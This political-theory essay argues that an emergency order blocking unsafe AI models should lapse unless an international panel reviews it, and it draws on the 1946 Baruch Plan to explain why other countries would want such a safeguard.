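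Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This would be only a partial improvement for the rest of the world, because an American law would give rights mainly to American companies. A republican version would let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 30 days unless a panel that included other countries had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. The panel could also order tests of the leading power's own models.

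In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. No state could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected to be outvoted and partly because the Americans would keep their bombs in the meantime. Stalin also wanted his own bomb, so fairer terms might not have persuaded him. But a state that already has a dangerous technology can hardly expect others to give up that technology first and trust it to do the same.

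An emergency could still arise in which no panel exists and a state has to act alone or let many people die. Republicans need not say that it should let them die, because they can regard domination as a great evil without regarding it as the only one. If the state acted alone, it would owe the people it had overridden an account of its evidence and a say in what happened next. Leaders who expect such emergencies have the least excuse for not setting up the panel beforehand.
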